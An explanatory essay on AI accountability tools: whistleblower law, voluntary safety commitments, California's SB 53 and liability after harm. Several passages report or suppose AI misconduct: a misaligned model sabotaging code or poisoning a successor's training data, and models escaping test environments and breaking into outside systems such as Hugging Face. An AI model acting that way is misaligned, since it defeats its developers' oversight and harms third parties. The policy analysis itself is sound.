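# Whistleblower Protection, Voluntary Commitments, Binding Rules and Enforcement After Harm in AI Governance

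## Four ways to hold AI developers to account

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Laws usually identify them by the computing power they spend on training, and sometimes also by revenue. Some dangers that worry governments, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control, could appear inside the company before any customer uses the product. Governments and the public can hold these companies to account in four main ways. They can protect employees who report danger, rely on the companies' own promises, impose legal duties that apply before any harm occurs, or sue and penalise the companies afterwards. All four depend on information, nearly all of which the company holds at first.

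### What outsiders cannot see

Most of what the public knows about an AI developer's practices comes from what the developer chose or was required to release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and compares AI with the energy industry. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative.

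Outsiders learn a little more about a model once it is on sale, because users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take an interest. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only inside the company produces none of these signals. Such a model may also run with fewer safeguards. Developers use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research, and may let internal models read private code or start training runs. AI developers face little of the oversight applied to nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, or to drug companies, which must send regulators their trial plans before and during testing.

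So a model can cause harm before it is released. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned or compromised model that helps with research could plant weaknesses in code or poison its successor's training data. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic was already running its most capable model only internally, which outsiders know because Anthropic disclosed it. More such models may follow. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release. The group is small, and several participants also said that commercial pressure and leaks work against keeping models in-house.

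AI developers have not been disclosing more. Their average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025). The index changed its criteria and added companies that year, so part of the fall may come from those changes. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies' scores to how willing each company is to disclose, rather than to any industry-wide incentive.

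Developers sometimes let outsiders examine their work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research. Charnock and colleagues note that in a similar collaboration, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions. Reviewers can learn a good deal this way, but the company still chooses the reviewers and decides what they read.

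### The tools on one timeline

Each tool can have an effect only at certain points in a sequence of five events: a danger arises, someone inside the company notices it, the company decides what to do, harm occurs, and someone is held liable. Real cases are messier, and harm may never occur.

**Whistleblower protection** is law that forbids employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger to specified recipients. Workers report what they know first-hand, at any point after noticing the danger but preferably before the company's decision has done damage. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the European Union's whistleblower law, describes such reports in its preamble as an "upstream component" of enforcement. That description is about right, because workers can only supply information and others must act on it.

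A **voluntary commitment** is a company's public promise about safety that no law required it to make. Many of these promises are part of a safety framework, a developer's written plan for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any the tests find. The company makes its decisions with everything it knows and full control of the model, but no outsider can compel it to keep its promises.

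A **binding duty** is an obligation set by law that applies before any harm occurs, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents. A regulator or attorney general uses tips and the company's filings to enforce it, and can seek fines or court orders for a breach even if nobody was harmed. The main American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026.

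**Enforcement after harm** covers the private lawsuits, government lawsuits and penalties that follow an injury or incident. Injured people or public authorities can win damages or penalties, using evidence that a court can force the company to hand over. A company that expects to pay later may make different decisions before any harm occurs.

| Tool | Who acts | On what information | With what power | When |
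|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | A worker | What the worker sees on the job | To inform someone who can act | After noticing the danger |
| Voluntary commitments | The company | Everything the company knows | Full control of the model | When the company decides |
| Binding duties | A regulator or attorney general | Company filings and tips | Fines and court orders | Before harm, or without any |
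| Enforcement after harm | Injured people and governments | Evidence of the injury, and company records | Damages and penalties | After harm |

### The parts of a whistleblower law

Small differences in the wording of a whistleblower law decide whether a worker is protected. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields because of who makes it, what it concerns and who receives it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, divides the law into those three parts and adds a fourth, the remedy for a worker whose employer retaliates. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or other punishment for making a report.

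*Who is protected.* The consolidated text of the EU directive (European Union, 2024) protects employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and people who work for contractors. It also protects former workers, job applicants, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report. California's SB 53 protects only employees. LawAI considers this a serious gap, since AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of flaws. SB 53 also creates a special category of "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (the events that developers must report to the state). Depending on how courts interpret that definition, it could include much of a company's staff or only part of its safety team.

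Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. Others also cover dangers that break no law, but how serious the danger must be varies widely. Illinois protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. New York's general law can cover significant harm to a single person. SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger arising from catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable risk that certain kinds of AI event will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

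No single federal law protects whistleblowers across the private sector. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that Congress passed the Whistleblower Protection Act for government employees in 1989 and has since put protections into more than fifty other statutes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the existing protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that warnings about AI safety generally fall outside them.

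A worker who suffers retaliation can usually sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or their old job back. The outcome depends largely on who must prove what. Under the European Union's directive, a worker must show that they made a report and then suffered a detriment, and the court presumes that the report caused the detriment unless the employer proves otherwise. Under the text of SB 53, which the policy database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the worker must also show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway.

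### Inside the company, to a regulator, or to the press

Who receives the report matters just as much. An internal report reaches the people who can fix the problem fastest, but they may also be the people who caused it. SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. LawAI thinks companies will probably be able to work out who sent a report, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, which leaves fewer possible senders. The law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the sender.

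A regulator is outside the company's chain of command and may have legal power over the company. The European Union tells its member states to encourage internal reporting where it can work safely, but lets workers go straight to the authorities. In September 2026 New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). California's attorney general runs a hotline whose staff must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Since 2016 federal law has also given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of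 law.

Disclosure to the press can reach everyone, but the law protects it least. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. The European Union protects it under certain conditions, for example when an earlier report to the authorities brought no appropriate action within the deadline, or when the worker reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger or that the authorities are colluding with the wrongdoer. Public disclosure may also harm more than the company's interests, since details of what a dangerous model can do might help someone reproduce it, as LawAI notes.

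Workers often try more than one route. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that half of 30 well-known whistleblowers from various industries made their first report outside their organisation, and over 80% made their last report outside it. Choosing well-known cases probably inflates both figures, because complaints that managers quietly resolve don't make the news. However, the shift towards external reporting matches earlier research.

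### One skipped test

An invented case illustrates how the tools work. A week before a release, an engineer at a large AI developer in California learns that her colleagues skipped a safety test that the company's published safety framework requires. The test measures how much the model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, and without it nobody knows whether this model is dangerous.

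Suppose first that the framework is only a voluntary commitment. The engineer tells her manager, who can delay the release to run the test or decide that the schedule matters more. If the manager keeps to the schedule, the company has broken its word. Customers and journalists might be angry if they knew, but only people who work at the company know.

SB 53 creates a binding duty by requiring a large developer to follow its own published framework. A company that skips the test can therefore face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the attorney general can seek. Falsely announcing that it ran every required test would be a further violation. But the attorney general still has to find out about these violations, and Kwon and Casper found no independent mechanism in SB 53 for verifying what companies report.

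The engineer could supply the missing fact, and the duty helps her too. Because skipping the test is now a breach of law, any employee, whatever her job title, who has reasonable cause to believe it happened can report it to the government or a superior, and the company may not punish her for it. If the framework were still only a promise, she would have to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. That is hard to establish from a missing result, because the test would have revealed the danger. If she were a contractor, California's law would probably not protect her in either situation. She also could not count on protection if she called a newspaper.

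Now suppose she keeps quiet. The company releases the model, and months later someone uses it to make a pathogen that kills people. The victims' families sue, and perhaps the state does too. Their lawyers obtain the company's records, find no record of the test, and argue that the company was careless. If the engineer emailed a colleague about her worry, that email might become important evidence. But if no one makes such a pathogen, no one has an injury to sue over, and the skipped test may stay secret for good.

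A government can use all four tools at once, and SB 53 already combines several of them. The disagreement is about which to rely on most, since each has limits on its own. An employee with full legal protection still cannot make anyone act on a warning. A company can abandon a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and a regulator cannot enforce a rule if it never learns that the rule was broken. A court can make a company hand over records and money, but only after someone has been harmed.

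## The case for protecting insiders who report danger

The people who build and test a model are usually the first to learn that it is dangerous, and sometimes nobody else has the expertise to recognise the danger. The case for protecting them rests mainly on this early knowledge. Bullock and Arnold (2025), both at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that government agencies cannot realistically keep pace with AI development, so they should hear from the people who can. Fear of losing their jobs keeps some of those people quiet. A law against retaliation reduces that fear and signals that the government wants their reports.

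Whistleblower protection also asks little of companies. A company can comply with a basic whistleblower law without filing paperwork, waiting for permission or changing how it tests its models, as long as it does not punish employees who lawfully report to the government. Bullock and Arnold call such laws "light-touch" in their comments on a California policy report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). Lawmakers also do not have to predict which safety tests will still make sense in two years, because the law prescribes no technical standard. However, a company that dismisses a poor performer who once filed a report may have to prove in court that the report was not the reason.

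Some people who oppose heavier rules support protections this modest. Bullock and Arnold note that Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy commentator Dean Ball both reacted favourably to an early version of SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who led an effort in Congress to override state AI laws, co-sponsored the House version. More than thirty senators belong to a caucus on whistleblower protection, according to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*. On *A Right to Warn*, a Lawfare podcast episode about the bill, Bullock said he could not see it as a giveaway to industry and that at worst it does too little. Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026.

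The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, makes a similar argument but trusts the companies less. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for these firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites past attempts to silence staff as a reason not to assume that companies will deal with misconduct unprompted. The best-known attempt was at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

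In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the Vox passage quoted in Willison (2024). Employees who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many this was probably worth millions of dollars. The agreement went beyond protecting secrets, because it also banned criticism based on facts that were already public.

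Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. By his rough estimate, it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that documents later leaked to Vox cast doubt on this, since Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. OpenAI then told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also promised to stop enforcing the non-disparagement terms and to drop them from its standard exit paperwork, according to the CNBC report quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*.

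No law forced OpenAI to back down. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the change to media coverage and say Kokotajlo had little legal protection. Bullock and Arnold add that the company's promise did not change the law, so another developer could put the same terms in its contracts. A court might refuse to enforce those terms against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee cannot be sure of that in advance, and fear of a lawsuit may keep them quiet.

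### The 2024 letter and the securities complaint

Kokotajlo's refusal started the conversations that led to an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on June 4, 2024. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and hold a great deal of information that they need not share. Until governments can oversee these companies effectively, they wrote, employees are among the few people able to hold them to account. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

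1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, enforce none, and never punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let current and former employees raise concerns openly, including with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
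4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth request is the boldest, but the signatories accepted that employees should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists, and should never release confidential information unnecessarily. The signatories addressed all four requests to the companies, so a developer that agreed to them would have been making another voluntary commitment.

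A month later, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI's contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), published by their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, describes the allegations. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses allegedly made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. The company also allegedly required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, to keep the agreements themselves secret, and to waive payments that Congress had created to reward and compensate whistleblowers. The complainants wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell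 past and present staff about their right to report.

It made sense to take a worry about AI safety to the SEC, a financial regulator, because it already had a rule against contracts that stop people from reporting securities violations to it. No agency had an equivalent rule for AI risks. The complaint also drew political attention. In a letter to Altman that August, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and how many employees had sought its permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023.

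### What OpenAI changed

Of the four requests, OpenAI has made the most progress on the first, dropping the non-disparagement terms and the threat to equity. It has partly met the second. According to OpenAI (2026), its anonymous reporting line dates from April 2024, before the letter. In October 2024 it became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, and in January 2026 it replaced the three-page policy with a thirteen-page one.

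The new version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows employees to report to outside authorities without telling the company first. They may also raise safety concerns that involve no breach of law or policy. The compliance team reviews these with experts and can pass them to senior leaders or a board committee. The review aims to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI specifies that it is not a formal investigation. A worried employee may therefore learn only that the right people are deciding and have enough information.

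The other two requests remain largely unmet. The policy protects reports made inside the company or to government bodies, and mentions disclosure to the public only in its appendix on European law. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment by the nonprofit AIWI, rated the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. At the time, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies. But OpenAI's ban on retaliation may not be enforceable where no statute backs it, because American technology companies usually keep the right to dismiss staff at will.

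### Dangers that break no law

The 2024 signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. That was a fair description of American law, in which federal protections are scattered across separate statutes. Railway workers may report hazardous conditions even if nobody has broken a rule, but AI workers have no such federal protection. California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, has long protected employees who report any legal violation to the government or within the company. Workers not covered by these statutes may still have a claim, since judges in many states forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy. LawAI warns that it is often hard to predict whether a court will apply that principle, even with a lawyer's help.

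Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with a hypothetical company. Its testers find that once someone gets past a new model's safeguards, the model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own employees consider easy to evade, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, an employee who confidentially reported this to the government and was fired for it might have had no legal recourse.

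SB 53 has since narrowed the gap by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework. But if the framework was weak and the company followed it, the employee would need to show a catastrophic risk. Tens of millions of dollars in damage is far too little to qualify, so unless the attacks also threatened many lives, the employee would be little better off than before.

Sayidali and colleagues raise the same problem with a real event. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. Grassley's bill would address such cases by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, whether or not the danger is illegal.

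### "Pacing the Frontier"

Insiders can also speak publicly as a group. On July 28, 2026, employees of several rival AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, through both technology and governance. They were concerned that AI systems might begin to design their successors faster than people could understand or control them. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

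No current OpenAI employee signed the 2024 letter by name. Employees take little risk when they sign a letter alongside their bosses, and the signatories in 2026 included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a supportive statement that OpenAI itself issued.

The statement is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI is common among people who build it, including those with a lot to lose from a slowdown. It is weaker evidence for whistleblower protection. The signatories exposed no wrongdoing and asked for something their employers could also want, since a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals. An employee who knows that their company has hidden a test result is much more isolated, and a regulator would learn far more from that employee's report than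 from a public statement with many signatories.

### Leaks and false alarms

OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. In Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to the 2024 letter by pointing to the company's anonymous hotline and warning that unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors, including countries trying to overtake the United States in AI.

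LawAI accepts much of the objection. If the law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring one employee who had access to them. LawAI would therefore limit who may receive a protected report, for instance to a government office that can handle sensitive material securely. That seems right for model weights and for instructions that would help someone build a weapon. A company probably also has less to fear from a secure hotline than from a frustrated employee who can get only a journalist to listen.

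However, the 2024 signatories wanted employees to be free to go public if every other route failed, and Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that Grassley's bill would probably not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. Press coverage made OpenAI abandon its exit terms, but the bill would probably not have protected an employee who gave those documents to Vox.

Employers and employees may also disagree about whether something was a leak or a warning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company reprimanded him for sharing a memo about its poor security with the board, and later fired him for leaking information that he says was not confidential. *OpenAI #8* relays his account with the caution that it is only one side of the story. A similar dispute arose in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.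 The researchers deny it, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026).

Insiders can also be wrong. An engineer who sees only one team's work may not know about a safeguard another team has built, and an employee with a grudge may exaggerate. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accusations around the 2024 letter thin, but acknowledged that the signatories' contracts might have stopped them from saying more.

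Defenders of protection reply that a whistleblower law protects a worker who had reasonable grounds for concern, even if the agency investigates and finds nothing. Bullock and Arnold expect the requirement of a "substantial and specific" danger to exclude highly speculative fears. That would spare companies and agencies some false alarms, but it might also exclude some of the warnings that the 2024 signatories most wanted to give. Their concerns included humans losing control of AI systems, which an employee may find hard to describe specifically before it happens.

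Self-interest probably keeps more people quiet than it prompts to speak out. Many AI employees own part of their company, so they stand to gain from a successful release and lose from a scandal. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists such shared rewards among the reasons staff might hide problems from outside reviewers. Kokotajlo, for example, had about $2 million at stake when deciding whether to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

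### Candour inside the company

Whistleblower protection could make colleagues less honest with one another. Safety work depends on people writing down half-formed doubts, but engineers may record fewer of them if their notes might reach a regulator, and managers may stop inviting people known to raise concerns to meetings. Employees may also hold back when outsiders review a company's safety practices, for fear of legal trouble or of breaching their contracts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, however, recommends strong whistleblower protection as one remedy for this self-censorship.

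Both effects could be real. Protection makes it safer to speak to a regulator, but it does not help an engineer who fears that a colleague will report a careless email. Any loss of candour also depends on how candid staff are now. In interviews with current and former insiders, AIWI found that many did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that using it would be pointless or even a trap, and one expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for doing so. AIWI campaigns on this issue, and its open call does not say how many people it interviewed, so the interviews show that some insiders distrust these systems but not how common that distrust is.

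AIWI also cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies, which found that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. That should somewhat reassure managers who fear getting many complaints. But well-run companies may attract more reports, and reporting a problem to one's employer is different from reporting it to the government.

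### A report compels nothing

Even under a perfect whistleblower law, someone other than the whistleblower decides how to respond to a report. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, that Microsoft's Copilot Designer image generator was producing violent content alongside images of children. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) reports that Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes.

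AIWI examined six cases involving named technology whistleblowers and reports more hopeful results, with each leading to some change at the company. In one, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after executives blocked her research. AIWI credits her case with helping to create Google's responsible AI unit. But "some change" is a low bar, and people are more likely to have heard of a whistleblower who achieved something.

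Cortese and colleagues argue that insiders matter more as the federal government deregulates, because they may be the only people left who can expose a danger. This holds for discovering dangers but much less for stopping them, because a government that has given up its powers over AI companies can do little with a tip except publicise it or ask the company to reconsider. Whistleblower protection is therefore a poor substitute for regulation, even though its low cost makes it attractive to people who want less regulation.

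Bullock and Arnold told California's working group that handling reports properly may matter even more than protecting the people who make them, and warned that officials might ignore important information without a clear chain of command. They proposed a secure state office or hotline with set procedures for receiving, sharing and acting on reports. Its staff could quickly get a warning to the right official, but that official would still need the legal power to act on it.

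## The case for voluntary commitments, and how far companies have kept them

The best argument for relying on voluntary commitments is that a company knows more about its own model than anyone else does and can act faster. If it finds a danger, it can fix the model, delay it or shut it down the same day, without a new law or a court order.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes skill, because a tester who prompts it poorly may wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability. Many of the people with this skill work for the model's developer. Some of the necessary methods may not exist yet, and a legislature cannot usefully order companies to use methods that nobody has developed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve companies' frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The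 frameworks were weakest on analysing risk, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the researchers suggest that this may need new methods.

Companies can also revise a promise as soon as they learn something new. Anthropic updated its framework in May 2025 and replaced it with a new version nine months later. Most legislatures could not amend a technical statute that quickly.

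Voluntary commitments can also apply across borders. California's laws have little effect on a developer in Beijing or Abu Dhabi, but developers from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China all signed the same set of commitments in 2024.

Finally, voluntary commitments can become the basis for law. California and the European Union now both base legal duties on safety frameworks, which companies were writing before any law required them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the White House voluntary commitments among the existing "building blocks" of a national system. Lawmakers who start from what companies already do are less likely to demand something impossible. However, companies that shape the law this way also have a chance to leave out whatever they would find expensive.

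In the United States, the realistic alternative to a voluntary commitment has often been no federal rule at all. In September 2026, the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Someone who would rather have a law might still accept a voluntary commitment in the meantime.

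### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised to:

- test models before release, with help from outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
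- let outsiders report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated content
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- research AI's risks to society
- use AI to address society's greatest challenges

The companies intended these promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground. Some of the promises are much easier to check than others. It is obvious when a company has not produced a promised report, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a company broke a promise to address society's greatest challenges.

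The commitments that companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Stelling and colleagues count twelve companies that published frameworks. Six other signatories had not: Mistral AI in France, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, Inflection AI in the United States, and 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI in China. The commitments therefore spread internationally more easily than compliance did. Two other major Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not signed at all.

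Most of the frameworks use "if-then" rules. If tests show that a model has reached a specified level of ability, for instance in helping to make a biological weapon, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it continues. These rules are more specific than a general promise to be careful, so an outsider could, at least in principle, check whether a company has kept them.

The next American agreements were less open. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a White House meeting in August 2026 produced another voluntary framework for frontier models. As the headline indicates, the government did not publish the rules, so they create no public pressure to comply.

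### The 2026 White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump had adopted for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's Elon Musk. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed cases in which their models reached outside systems during testing.

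The Accord has one page of text and one of signatures. Each company agrees to set up four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
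3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They face no penalty for breaking any of these commitments. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

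Those involved disagreed about how much the Accord had achieved. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, as treating it as "mission accomplished". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing frontier development, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg used the same phrase and added that the whole industry could accept such an agreement, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

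The accord's text leaves room for both Sacks's reading and Amodei's. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes a passage saying that it "may make sense to codify" the steps into law over time, which Amodei can cite, and that the companies are committed to them regardless, which Sacks can cite.

The Accord includes commitments that most of its signatories had not previously made. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks on internal auditing of AI risk, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia got zero, and none of the six signatories got more than 25%. On board-level oversight, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic 25%, and the other four 10% or less. If all six companies carry out the Accord, several will have checks that their frameworks barely covered.

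Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether they do. The auditors report to the company's board, and their findings do not go to the government or the public under any of the four layers. The company also chooses its auditors, who may want to be hired again. Internal checks depend on staff feeling free to deliver bad news, and OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers after the signing may discourage them from doing so.

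### What can make a company keep its word

Without a legal penalty, a promise constrains a company only if breaking it would harm the company in some other way. The most obvious harm is to its reputation, though only if people hear about the breach. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. Hiring may matter more than sales, since many skilled researchers care about safety and can choose between several employers.

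Investors have some reason to care about safety, because they can lose a great deal if a model causes a disaster, but they also want growth. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning makes it harder for investors to complain later that they weren't told, but it doesn't make the technology safer. The same day, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

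Competition can strengthen or weaken voluntary commitments. When one company publishes detailed safety thresholds or hires an outside auditor, its rivals find it harder to claim that doing so is impractical. But a company that stops to fix a problem may lose customers to one that does not. Several frameworks now let a company consider its rivals' behaviour when judging its own risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry, because each company can use the others' behaviour to justify its own.

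Regulators can use consumer-protection law to punish companies for breaking some voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it has often treated false privacy promises as deceptive. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had misled users about their privacy, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating the resulting order. The Commission could try the same approach with an AI company that announced safety tests it never ran.

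Treating broken commitments as deception has limits. Deception requires a false statement, so a company faces less legal risk if it promises little or openly revises a promise before breaking it. Lawyers would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is easier for promises about privacy than for promises about testing AI models for biological weapons risks. Cautious wording protects companies too, because it is hard to prove that a company lied when it said it "may consider" a pause.

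### How companies score

The fullest study of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and three co-authors. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and applied it to what all 16 signatories had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

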